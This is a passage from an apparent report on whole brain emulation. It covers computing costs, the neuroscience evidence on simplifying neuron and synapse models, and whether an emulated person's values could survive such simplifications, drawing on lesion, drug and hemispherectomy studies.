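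The $80,000 estimate already excludes glia, neuromodulators and a realistic body, so leaving them out saves nothing more, and including them would raise it. Researchers disagree about how much of the body matters. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the argument that hormones and other body chemistry constantly shape a person's mood and drives, and that people's movements are tuned to their own limbs. The counterargument is that people lose limbs and organs without losing their memories or becoming someone else.

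**Removing regions** could sharply reduce the computing needed to simulate neurons. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, holds roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Without it, the neuron calculations would need fewer than 500 processors instead of 2,300. But the result would no longer be a whole brain emulation as defined in the 2025 review by Zanichelli and colleagues, which sets the threshold at 95% of neurons in the web edition and 90% in the full report.

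**Replacing the model with a trained network** offers the largest possible saving. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. That is about 300 times less than the reference model needs even with event-driven updating, and a single H100 can approach it on the dense calculations that suit trained networks. But Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to match human performance, given the right software, not to copy a particular person. Distilled emulations, which developers would train to reproduce the activity or behaviour of a more detailed emulation, lie between a copy and an ordinary AI.

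Developers would probably combine several of these savings, and Linssen and Koene point out that effects too subtle to notice individually could interact strongly. An emulation might tolerate synapse pruning or half precision alone, but not both together. Passing a separate test for each saving would therefore not show that the finished emulation was sound, and ten optional savings can be combined in 1,024 ways.

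### Matching the cost of a human worker

Commercial pressure could push these cuts until an emulation costs no more than the person it replaces. Binder puts the cost of a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour. At $2 per processor-hour, that would rent 100 H100 processors with a total of 8 terabytes of memory.

The 100 processors' eight terabytes of memory is 6.4 × 10¹³ bits, or 0.38 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses, which is less than it takes to store a yes or no. Binder estimates that describing a synapse (what it connects, how strong it is, its type and its position) takes about 100 bits, and running one with plasticity at half precision takes about 160. At about 160 bits each, the processors could hold around 390 billion synapses, or four or five per neuron instead of about 2,000.

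They would also be far too slow. The neuron calculations alone need about 2,300 H100s to run in real time, and pruning synapses doesn't reduce them, so 100 processors would run the neurons at less than a twentieth of real speed even with every synapse deleted. At $2 per processor-hour, any real-time emulation that keeps the five-compartment model would cost at least about $4,600 an hour.

If hardware became ten times cheaper, the same $200 would buy 1,000 processors with 80 terabytes of memory, or just under 4 bits per synapse. That memory could hold about 2% of the synapses, while the most aggressive pruning Binder considers would keep 10%. Simulating the neurons would still take more than twice as many processors as the company could afford. Switching to leaky integrate-and-fire neurons would solve the processor shortage, since they need at least 86 times less computation, but it would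 remove the ion channels and branches from every cell. The company would have to delete nearly all the connections and simplify all the neurons just to match the cost of a human.

A customer might pay far more than $200 an hour for one particular person's judgement, which would ease the pressure to cut costs. Running the emulation faster could also help. Binder thinks a full-sized one might reach five times human speed, which would spread its cost over more hours of thought. At human speed, processors would have to become 400 times cheaper, or about half a cent an hour, for the unpruned $80,000-an-hour emulation to match the worker's price. At five times that speed, they would still have to become 80 times cheaper.

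## What happens to neural circuits when their models are simplified?

Neuroscientists have simplified neuron models since the 1960s, partly to understand them and partly to make them run on the computers available at the time. A typical study starts with a detailed model, builds a version that needs less computation, gives both the same input and compares the results. A developer trying to reduce the computation an emulation needs would do much the same.

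The studies below come from computational neuroscience, and most cover single cells or small pieces of rodent cortex over seconds or minutes of activity. They usually measure how well one model matches another, so they can't reveal errors that both models share. None of them tests months of learning or anything like values.

### Replacing branched neurons with points

A typical cortical neuron receives most of its synapses on its dendrites, which branch like a tree. A signal that arrives far out on a dendrite weakens and takes longer to reach the cell body, and signals that arrive close together can amplify one another. In a point neuron, all the input arrives in the same place.

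Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016), in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, applied this simplification throughout a circuit. They started with the Blue Brain Project's model of a column of rat cortex with 31,346 branched neurons. First they moved every synapse to the cell body and added a filter that weakens and delays its signal, roughly as the dendrite would have. The filter had to remove more than 90% of the signal from the most distant synapses. Then they replaced each cell with a point neuron whose threshold shifts after every spike, and fitted its 14 parameters to the detailed cell's behaviour.

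They did the fitting around an "operating point", a level of background activity chosen to resemble that of a living brain. Near that point, the simplified circuit's overall activity matched the original's, and it still switched from irregular to synchronised firing as calcium levels rose. Most individual neurons also kept their characteristic responses when the team simulated touching a single whisker.

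However, signals travelled less well in the simplified circuit. Its central response to a stimulus was about 25% weaker than in the detailed model, and much less activity reached the edges. In the detailed circuit, a stronger stimulus produced a larger response at the edge, but in the simplified one, stimulus strength made almost no difference there at lower calcium levels. Correlations between groups of neurons also faded over a shorter distance, 176 micrometres instead of 284.

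Nobody knows how such losses would add up across a whole brain. If a signal passed through five regions and each weakened it by 25%, less than a quarter of it would be left. Real circuits might compensate, but a test on one small column can't show that they would.

Rössert and colleagues repaired some of the damage by raising the calcium level. Precise three-neuron firing patterns, which had become much rarer, then became more common than in the original. Correlations came close to their original range only when the circuit was on the verge of synchronised firing. A developer who adjusted one setting until one measurement looked right could therefore make another worse. The team could not tell whether point neurons in general or their particular method caused the loss of correlations.

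The simplified circuit was also less accurate away from the operating point. With background input 7% lower, it was more active than the detailed circuit, even though the fitting data included cells at that level. It also kept firing between synchronised bursts, when the detailed circuit fell nearly silent.

The fitting failed for 6,412 cells, about a fifth of the total, and the team replaced each with a randomly chosen successful model of the same cell type. This is a sensible fix in a study of how cortex generally works, but it would be a serious problem in an emulation of a particular person. At the same failure rate, an emulation of a human brain would have generic substitutes for about 17 billion neurons. Some of the substitutes in the rat circuit also behaved abnormally, and 18 cells fired more than 150 times a second.

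A larger model of mouse visual cortex gives a more encouraging result. In *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models*, Billeh and colleagues (2020) built a circuit of about 230,000 neurons in two versions, one with branched neurons and one with point neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections. The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates.

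That is good evidence that point neurons can reproduce average activity in a large circuit. It is weaker evidence that they can replace branched neurons without other changes, because the researchers tuned both versions to match recordings. The two versions are also more alike than they sound, because even the detailed one has branched neurons only in a core with a radius of 400 micrometres, less than a quarter of the circuit's area. Simple integrate-and-fire neurons surround the core out to a radius of 845 micrometres.

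Researchers are also trying to convert simple models into detailed ones. *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks* (2025), a conference abstract, proposes matching each point neuron to a detailed model so that the same network can run at several levels of detail. Developers might use this to check a simplified emulation by restoring detail to one region at a time. But the restored detail would come from a model of a similar cell, so it could not recover anything unique to the original person's neuron.

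*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) models the fruit fly brain with the simple neurons and synapse counts that Eon later built into its virtual fly. Shiu and colleagues activated taste neurons in the model and predicted which other cells would respond and which would help to start feeding. Experiments on real flies supported these predictions. So a wiring map can be informative even when the model's neurons are very crude.

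However, predicting which cells take part in a reflex is much easier than predicting exactly when they fire, and the model's success provides very little evidence about update rules.

### How many compartments does a neuron need?

Instead of removing the dendrites altogether, developers could merge a detailed model's hundreds of compartments into a smaller number.

In *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues (2020) replaced each main dendrite with a single unbranched cylinder. They calculated the cylinder's length and width so that a steady current would have the same effect on the cell body as before. They then placed each synapse at the point on the cylinder where its effect on the cell body would stay the same.

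The main example was a large rat pyramidal cell with 10,000 synapses. The reduction cut it from 642 compartments to 50. Given the same random input, the detailed cell fired 11.8 times a second and the reduced cell 11.3 times. The pair scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 means that every spike in one model has a matching spike in the other. Simulating 50 seconds of activity took 2,906 seconds with the detailed cell and 69 with the reduced one, which was 42 times faster.

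The match was poor when the cell fired slowly and its synapses included NMDA receptors, which pass much more current when the membrane around them is already active. The match improved above about seven spikes a second, but cortical neurons usually fire more slowly than that, so the method is least accurate in the range that matters most for a cortical emulation. When the team tried the method on 88 more cells of eight types, the average score for each type ranged from 0.43 to 0.86.

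NMDA receptors are hard to represent in a reduced model because their effect depends on the local voltage. Two branches of a real neuron can have quite different voltages at the same moment, but a model that merges them gives both roughly the average. Amsalem and colleagues found that the reduced cell could still produce the large calcium spikes that spread through its main dendrite, although it was slightly too excitable and sometimes fired an extra time. Small spikes confined to one branch would disappear in the average, so the researchers advise modelling the full dendritic tree if those spikes matter.

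In another test, they activated 12 synapses along one branch in different orders. A real neuron responds more strongly when the sequence runs towards the cell body than when it runs away, which may help it detect the direction of movement. The reduced neuron preserved the relative sizes of these responses almost perfectly, but the responses were too large, by 4.8 millivolts on average when NMDA receptors were involved. In a working network, the extra voltage could make a cell fire when the original would not have.

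Averaging the branches might harm learning more than immediate behaviour. Many update rules depend on the voltage or calcium at the synapse itself. If a quiet branch and an active branch share one average voltage, the model could strengthen synapses on the quiet branch that the real neuron would not. The detailed and simplified models would produce nearly the same spikes at first but diverge as they learned. This is an inference from how the method works, since the study did not include long-term plasticity. Amsalem and colleagues hope that faster models will make it practical to simulate such slow changes.

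*Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses* (Wybo, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) describes software that simplifies a model of a neuron. The modeller chooses which places on the dendritic tree to keep, and the software finds the electrical properties that make those places respond as they did in the full neuron. A reduced model of a pyramidal cell reproduced 97% of the full model's spikes to within 6 milliseconds, and one of a Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, reproduced 89%.

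The comparison behind these scores was easier than it might seem, because the team had first removed the active channels from the dendrites of the full models. In separate tests that kept active channels, a single compartment spiked too late. Adding four compartments near the cell body largely corrected the delay by giving electrical charge somewhere to spread. This partly supports the five compartments per neuron assumed in the cost estimates. But five compartments can't also represent every distant branch where synapses might interact, and Amsalem's reduced cell still had ten times as many.

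Wybo and colleagues also tried cutting off branches and moving their synapses to the nearest remaining part of the tree. Rescaling the synapses preserved the neuron's responses, but only if the input did not fluctuate too much. They warn that a modeller who simplifies a neuron before connecting it to others may destroy an important arrangement of synapses without learning that it mattered.

Newer software reduces this risk by letting users adjust how much they simplify. *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics* extends Amsalem's method so that users can keep some branching instead of turning a whole subtree into one cylinder, though they still have to decide how much branching is enough.

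Beniaguev and colleagues (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how hard it is to imitate a neuron by training artificial networks to predict the spikes of a detailed pyramidal cell model, millisecond by millisecond. They needed networks five to eight layers deep. After they removed the NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

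The number of layers is a poor measure of how much computing a neuron requires, since another kind of network might imitate it with less. Still, much of the neuron's complexity seems to come from the same receptors that Amsalem's method handles badly. Simplifying every neuron in a brain would discard much of what single neurons can do, though it is unknown whether people use all of it.

### Fewer synapses, fewer bits and longer steps

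Synapse pruning has much less evidence behind it than merging compartments, even though the lowest estimates of the computing power needed for emulation rely on it. The Fudan team's human-scale simulation had far fewer synapses than a human brain, but the team had no complete version to compare it with.

A made-up example shows why the results are hard to guess. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 strong synapses, each with a strength of 9, and 1,000 weak ones, each with a strength of 1. Deleting the weak ones removes half of the synapses but only a tenth of the total strength. A developer could make up for the loss by strengthening the remaining synapses by a ninth, and the neuron's average activity might hardly change. But suppose some rare situation activates 500 of the weak synapses and none of the strong ones. The original neuron would receive an input of 500, and the pruned neuron nothing.

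The effect of pruning would therefore depend on what the weak synapses do. If they are mostly noise, or connections the brain is about to discard, pruning might be nearly harmless. If they hold faint memories or rarely used habits, an emulation could lose these and still seem normal in everyday conversation.

Some pruning would happen by accident, because reconstruction software misses some of the synapses in a scan. Linssen and Koene discuss such errors in a map of a fly larva's brain and argue that even rare omissions could matter cumulatively, depending on where they fall and how robustly the network stores information. In a person, the missing connections might erase or distort memories. Deliberate pruning would remove many more synapses in addition to those missed by the software.

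Developers could measure part of the damage now, without a human emulation. They could delete the weakest 10%, 50% and 90% of synapses from a detailed circuit, then compare its responses to familiar and unfamiliar stimuli with those of the original. Adding plasticity would let them test learning too.

Using fewer bits has a longer history. Ordinary scientific software uses 64-bit numbers, but Linssen and Koene cite neural models that use 8 bits or fewer, and some that use only one. Those models show that networks can work at low precision when they are designed for it. They are weak evidence about a network copied from a brain, because the brain's synaptic strengths developed without that limit. Analog neuromorphic chips would add errors from sources such as electrical noise, variation between components and unwanted coupling between neighbouring parts.

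Long time steps can cause false synchrony by rounding spike times. Suppose a simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, as in the reference model used for the cost estimates, and two neurons should fire 0.01 and 0.09 milliseconds into the same step. A simple program records both spikes at the end of the step, so they reach the next neuron together. Across millions of neurons, such coincidences add up, and the synchrony can spread because neurons respond strongly to simultaneous input.

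In *A general and efficient method for incorporating precise spike times in globally time-driven simulations*, Hanuschkin and colleagues (2010) proposed keeping the ordinary time steps but calculating when each spike occurs within them. Shorter steps also help. Rössert and colleagues used steps of 0.025 milliseconds, a quarter of the length assumed in the cost estimates. Developers can detect these errors fairly easily by rerunning the model with a shorter step or more bits.

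### Different circuits with the same behaviour

All of these studies evaluate a simplified model mainly by its activity. A close match is reassuring, but different mechanisms can produce the same activity. Linssen and Koene compare this to weather forecasting. A statistical model of recent temperatures and a detailed simulation of the atmosphere might both predict tomorrow's weather correctly, but their predictions would be much more likely to differ in conditions unlike any on record.

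The best-known example in neuroscience comes from a small circuit that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, with different synapse strengths and combinations of ion channels. Many very different versions produced almost the same rhythm, so someone who recorded only the rhythm could not have worked out which version produced it.

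Such hidden differences can matter when conditions change. For example, one neuron might receive 10 units of excitation and 8 of inhibition, while another receives 4 and 2. If their activity depends on excitation minus inhibition, both have a net input of 2 and behave identically. But a drug that halves the inhibition would raise the first neuron's net input to 6 and the second's only to 3.

Eve Marder's laboratory has found something similar in living crustaceans. Circuits that produced similar rhythms in normal conditions began to differ when the researchers changed the temperature or acidity, and under extreme conditions they broke down in different ways. It was hard to tell from the normal rhythms which circuits would fail, or how.

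An emulated person would also face unfamiliar conditions. A simplified emulation could match its original on every test its developers tried and still respond differently in those conditions, because the simplification had changed mechanisms the tests never exercised. A mild version of this happened in Rössert's circuit, which became too active when its background input was slightly reduced.

Researchers who build reduced models expect them to work only under limited conditions. *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins of in vivo recorded neuronal activity* points out that the right mathematical form for a reduced neuron may depend on the conditions and network under study. A scientist can build another reduced model for the next experiment, but an emulated person has to use the same brain throughout, so the emulation's developers would need a simplification that works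 in every situation the person might meet.

The crustacean results can also be read more optimistically, because if many combinations of synapses and channels produce the same rhythm, a modeller doesn't have to find the exact values. Living brains also seem to tolerate a lot of error, since they keep working as synapses form and disappear and neurons die. An emulation would start from a scan of the real wiring, which rules out most of the very different circuits in Prinz's simulations.

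More detail doesn't always make a model more accurate, either. Wybo and colleagues note that detailed models can have tens of thousands of parameters, while researchers can record from only a few places on each neuron, so the parameters may fit the noise in the recordings. In a competition to predict the spikes of real neurons on new data, a simple spiking model beat the detailed biophysical ones. Removing detail that nobody can measure properly might make an emulation slightly better.

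This reading is convincing, but it doesn't show that any particular simplification is safe. A circuit might work when excitation and inhibition are both strong or both weak, but fail when excitation is strong and inhibition is weak. Many combinations would then work, but changing one value without adjusting the other could still break the circuit. Living neurons make many of these adjustments themselves by changing their channels and synapses when their activity drifts too far, but an emulation with fixed channels and synapses could not.

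Tolerance of error is also less reassuring for an emulation of a particular person than for a model of a stomach rhythm. A lobster's stomach circuit works if it produces the right rhythm, whatever its parameters. Billions of people with differently wired brains can talk, plan and remember, but they don't all have the same values. Simplifying a model of one healthy brain could turn it into a model of another, and it would still pass every test of whether its circuits worked.

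## Do human values depend on the details that would be cut?

If an emulation could no longer speak or plan, its makers would notice at once and wouldn't put it to work. An emulation that kept its abilities but cared about different things would be much more dangerous. Whether this could happen depends on how much a human brain's values can change while its abilities stay intact.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of people whose brains have changed through injury, disease or medication. None of these changes is the same as deleting weak synapses or merging compartments. The studies can show that human values are sensitive to certain kinds of change, but we can't use them to predict what a particular simplification would do to an emulation.

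### Moral judgement after frontal damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the bottom of the frontal lobes near the midline, helps generate emotions, especially social ones such as compassion and guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143, and earlier research had found that people with this kind of damage still know the usual social and moral rules. But a psychologist who reviewed interviews and relatives' reports rated five of the six, including the patient with an IQ of 143, as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

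The researchers gave 50 imaginary situations to these patients, to 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and to 12 healthy people. Some situations had no moral content. Others involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The three groups answered both kinds similarly. But the patients were more willing than the other groups to cause harm for the greater good in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

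The whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The odds that a patient would endorse the harm were 4.7 times those for a healthy person. If healthy people endorsed such an act 40% of the time, patients would endorse it about 76% of the time. In eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient refused.

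Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules because they lacked the usual emotional reaction. The rules clearly forbid abandoning a baby for convenience, but they conflict when killing one person would save several. An emulation with a similar fault would answer most moral questions normally and give unusual answers only when its rules conflicted.

Six patients is a small sample, and nobody had asked them the same questions before their injuries, but other teams have found much the same thing. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (2012) cites three lesion studies that agree, and a later review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), concludes that these patients usually answer moral questions normally unless the question involves personally causing someone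 serious injury. They also tend to judge an act by its outcome and to overlook whether the person meant harm.

The findings are less consistent for other frontal injuries. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* cites studies in which people with brain injuries showed no preference for utilitarian answers but gave less developed reasons for their answers. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, add that researchers still don't know exactly what this area does.

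A utilitarian answer isn't necessarily wrong, and many philosophers would defend it, but the change in the answer weakens trust by origin because the person's past conduct is now a worse guide to it. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that the patients were also more likely than other people to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. They therefore hadn't simply become more utilitarian. Koenigs and colleagues attribute the rejections to poorly controlled anger. The game involved real money, whereas the dilemmas were hypothetical, so no one knows what the patients would have done on the bridge.

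Damage elsewhere can shift moral judgement in the opposite direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients who had lost tissue in the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, on both sides of the brain. They were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save others, and they showed more emotional arousal while deciding. An emulation's developers therefore couldn't protect its values by modelling only one "moral" region in full detail.

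Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, often changes people's character before it seriously affects their memory. Families may notice coldness or tactlessness in someone who still does well on ordinary cognitive tests. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* describes both these patients and those with frontal injuries as tending to lack empathy and to endorse personal harm for the greater good. The disease eventually destroys patients' abilities too, so it affects their values separately from their abilities only for a time.

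The age at which damage occurs also seems to matter. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a 2013 review, frontal lesions before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. People injured as adults have already learned how to treat others. An emulation of an adult would also start with that learning, but if a fault caused by simplification remained, it would affect everything the emulation learned afterwards.

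### Motives on dopamine and serotonin drugs

Drugs are probably a closer analogy to simplification than injuries are. A drug leaves the wiring in place and makes a small chemical change that affects many cells at once.

People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement, motivation and learning from reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors. Some patients then develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

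Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the largest early study of the problem in 2010. With a drug manufacturer's support, they interviewed 3,090 randomly selected patients at clinics in the United States and Canada, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. Wendling reports in *Dopa Therapy May Up Impulse Disorders in PD* that about 17% of the patients on dopamine agonists had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 7% of the others.

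Doctors had decided who received the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But later studies also link the drugs to impulse control disorders. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found these disorders in 15.4% of patients in Luxembourg who took dopamine agonists and 6.9% of those who didn't. Among patients followed for two years, the disorders became more common in those on the drugs. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* (2020), a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that higher doses carried more risk. The disease alone is an unlikely explanation, because untreated patients don't seem to have more of these symptoms than healthy people, and the symptoms often fade when doctors reduce the dose. A recent review, *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's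 disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026), also reports a high incidence among patients on the drugs.

The delay before impulse control disorders appear may matter most for emulation. In one group of patients who had no such disorder when they started a dopamine agonist, 39% developed one within four years, after a median of 23 months. An emulation with a similar fault could behave normally for more than a year.

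It's debatable whether these patients' values change. Someone who starts gambling while taking the drugs may disapprove of it as much as before but have less control over it. That would be a milder failure than a change in values, because the person could still ask for help. But doctors miss many cases because patients feel ashamed or don't recognise the problem, and patients' accounts often differ from those of their relatives. An emulation might be no better at reporting its own faults.

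Most people on the drugs had no disorder. In the Spanish study, those with a disorder were more likely to have had an impulsive personality beforehand. The same simplification could therefore change one emulated person and leave another almost unchanged, so success with one person would be limited evidence that the method was safe for another.

The compute estimates for emulation leave out neuromodulators, including dopamine. Developers who wanted an emulation to have normal motives would have to include them in some form, and the form needing the least compute would be a rough average level for each brain region. The Parkinson's evidence suggests that an average could be close enough for movement and speech but still wrong for motivation.

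Serotonin drugs can affect moral choices within hours. In a 2010 experiment, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin's effects. The volunteers became more likely to call harmful acts forbidden in emotional dilemmas, and less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Koenigs's patients showed the opposite pattern on both. Still, the shifts from this single dose were modest, and millions of people take similar drugs for years and are still considered the same people.

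### What survives the loss of half a brain

The best evidence that character is robust comes from hemispherectomy, in which surgeons remove or disconnect one side of the brain, usually in children with severe epilepsy. Eileen Vining and colleagues at Johns Hopkins followed 58 such children and reported in 1997 that they seemed to keep their memories, personalities and sense of humour. The children had lost far more brain tissue than Koenigs's patients.

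The two findings are compatible. Each hemisphere has its own ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so a child who loses one side still has the other, while Koenigs's patients had damage on both. Children's brains also reorganise more easily than adults', and the diseased hemisphere may have been contributing little before it was removed. The findings on children also rest on doctors' or parents' impressions of personality, which don't test moral judgement.

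The operation does show that the amount of lost tissue is a poor guide to how much a person will change. Whether enough of each function survives elsewhere matters more. This offers only limited reassurance about synapse pruning. If developers deleted the weakest synapses throughout the brain, both hemispheres would lose the same kinds of connection, and neither could make up for the other.

### Are the rules of learning more fragile?

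Binder thinks an emulation's forward dynamics are relatively robust to error, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Its update rules seem to him much more sensitive to small molecular changes. As evidence, he points out that antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam) impair memory formation, and sleep loss disrupts the protein synthesis that helps make memories last. He also cites a variant of the COMT gene that changes one amino acid in an enzyme and measurably affects how people think.

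If Binder is right, an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would be coherent and recognisable at first but gradually diverge from the original person. He compares this to chronic drug exposure, with changes in learning, emotional control and personality.

Errors in update rules are a good reason to expect gradual divergence. If a neuron fires slightly too late, the effect may disappear when the next input arrives, but an error in an update rule leaves a lasting change in the synapse, and the next update starts from there. Suppose a faulty rule strengthened certain synapses by an extra 0.1% each day. After a week they would be only 0.7% too strong, but after a year they would be 44% too strong unless something corrected the error. Living brains can correct such errors, but an emulation's correction mechanisms might be wrong too.

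The dopamine evidence fits this account well. Untreated Parkinson's patients learn normally from punishment but poorly from reward. Patients on dopamine agonists learn readily from winning but poorly from losing. Months of learning this way could plausibly turn an occasional bet into a compulsion, which would also explain why the disorders take so long to appear.

However, Binder's examples don't separate the two kinds of rule as neatly as he suggests. Benzodiazepines impair memory by strengthening inhibition between neurons within minutes, which is a change in forward dynamics. Crockett's volunteers changed their moral judgements within hours. According to Linssen and Koene, the COMT enzyme breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and the variant affects working memory, which holds information for seconds. The COMT example is also weak evidence of great sensitivity, because analyses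 that pool many studies have found little or no effect of the variant on most mental abilities.

Binder's case for robust forward dynamics has a bigger problem, because it is about ability rather than values. Koenigs's patients could also think and speak after losing brain tissue, but their moral judgement changed. An injury also leaves the surviving neurons working normally, whereas a simplified neuron model would make every neuron slightly wrong. That is more like being drunk than missing part of the brain, and alcohol affects judgement and self-control within an hour, long before any slow change in learning could matter.

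Binder's worry about update rules is therefore better supported than his reassurance about forward dynamics. Keeping the emulation's learning rules in full detail would help prevent slow drift, but it wouldn't make simplified neurons safe.

### The cells behind innate drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a more specific theory of where human motives come from. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which runs large-scale learning algorithms and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which does other things and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He puts more than 90% of the brain in the learning subsystem.

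On this view, the cortex starts out with very little knowledge. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares it to an untrained neural network, which could learn to drive a car or produce language. The steering subsystem provides the innate drives that guide its learning, such as hunger, pain and the wish for company. A baby doesn't know what a friend is, but if company feels good and loneliness feels bad, it will learn which people to seek out and how to keep their company. According to a summary of Byrnes's updated work in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, evolved mechanisms in the hypothalamus and brainstem ultimately ground all human motives, including concern for other people.

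If Byrnes is right, the cells behind compassion would take very little computing power to simulate. The cortex and cerebellum contain about 99% of the brain's neurons. Simulating the rest, including the whole steering subsystem, would take only about 20 of the 2,300 processors that Binder's estimates imply for neuron calculations. Developers would save almost no computing power by simplifying these areas, and they could exempt them from synapse pruning with little extra computation.

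Finding out how those cells work would be much harder. Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. The cortex is more uniform, so researchers can study one small patch and apply much of what they learn to the rest. Many cells in the hypothalamus also communicate through hormones and small proteins, which a wiring map doesn't show.

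Developers in a hurry would be tempted to approximate these groups. When the point-neuron fitting failed for some cells in the rat circuit, the researchers could borrow a model from another cell of the same type. For a small and unusual group in the hypothalamus, there might be no similar cells to borrow from. Developers might instead train a generic substitute until the emulation seemed to behave normally. That substitute could keep the emulation calm and polite without reproducing the signals that made the original person care about other people.

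Byrnes says his account is his own opinion, not a consensus, but recent atlases of brain cells give it some support. They show that neurons are most diverse in deep areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more of them. One would expect this if the cortex and cerebellum repeat a general design while the deep areas contain many special-purpose circuits. But the diversity of cells doesn't show which of them, if any, produce compassion.

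One objection to Byrnes's account comes from the lesion studies. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is part of his learning subsystem, yet damage there weakens guilt and empathy while leaving the hypothalamus intact. A defender could reply that innate drives supply the raw feeling, while the cortex learns which situations should trigger it. That is reasonable, but it means compassion depends on both systems and the connections between them, so a perfect model of the hypothalamus wouldn't be enough.

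The cortex is also less uniform than the simplest version of the theory suggests. Its areas differ in their layers, cell densities and receptors, and the Asterisk article accepts that some of the cortex's capacity for complex thought comes from structure present before learning. Byrnes places the amygdala in the learning subsystem, although neuroscientists have linked parts of it to unlearned fears.

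Innate drives can't fully explain a person's values, either. Siblings with similar drives can grow up to disagree about religion, politics and what they owe to strangers. If those differences come from learning, they are stored largely in the synapses of the cortex, where pruning would save the most memory. A poor model of the steering subsystem might make an emulation care less about other people in general, and heavy pruning might change its views about how to treat them.

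Byrnes's theory offers some hope, because if innate drives work in much the same way in everyone, researchers could characterise them once and reuse the results. Binder makes a similar argument about update rules, since he expects most individual differences to lie in the wiring. The work would still be expensive, but a careful project could spread the cost over many emulations. A shared model might miss inherited differences in how strongly people feel particular drives, so it would help more with making an emulation human than with reproducing a particular person.

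### How much does a small error matter?

A defender of simplified emulations can accept nearly all of this and still prefer them to trained AI. Someone who has taken an antidepressant for ten years, or who has damage to the frontal lobes, still has human needs, fears and attachments. A slightly faulty copy of a decent person could be much safer than a trained AI, which might have goals that no human has ever had.

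The clinical evidence supports this reply to some extent. Koenigs's patients refused all the plainly selfish acts, and more than 80% of the patients on dopamine agonists in Weintraub's study had no impulse-control disorder. Healthy people also vary a great deal. Those with alexithymia, who have trouble identifying their own feelings, also tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. An error that made an emulation somewhat more anxious, less patient or more willing to accept a painful trade-off would leave it well within the normal range, and people already work with colleagues who differ in these ways.

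But the human range also includes people who feel no remorse. If an error removed an emulation's guilt and compassion, the result could still be recognisably human, but few people would want to give it any power. The reply also supports trusting humans in general, not the particular person the developers chose. If a simplification changed the retired judge's motives, the remaining reason to trust her emulation would be that most people are fairly decent.

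Some errors might produce minds outside the human range. Binder thinks wrong update rules could push an emulation into states that a biological brain can't reach. Linssen and Koene warn that simplified emulations might develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature. Doctors have no experience of such disorders, so the fact that medicated people usually remain trustworthy is very weak evidence about emulations that have them.

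Errors that grow are also harder to excuse than errors that stay small. They could be difficult even to identify, since uploading itself may change people's personalities, needs and goals, as Linssen and Koene expect it to. If an emulated judge became colder after a year, her developers would have to work out whether she was reacting to life without a body or one of her update rules was wrong. A patient who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist can often stop on a lower dose, but developers can't repair an update rule until they know which one is wrong.

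## Could tests show that a cheaper emulation still has its original's values?

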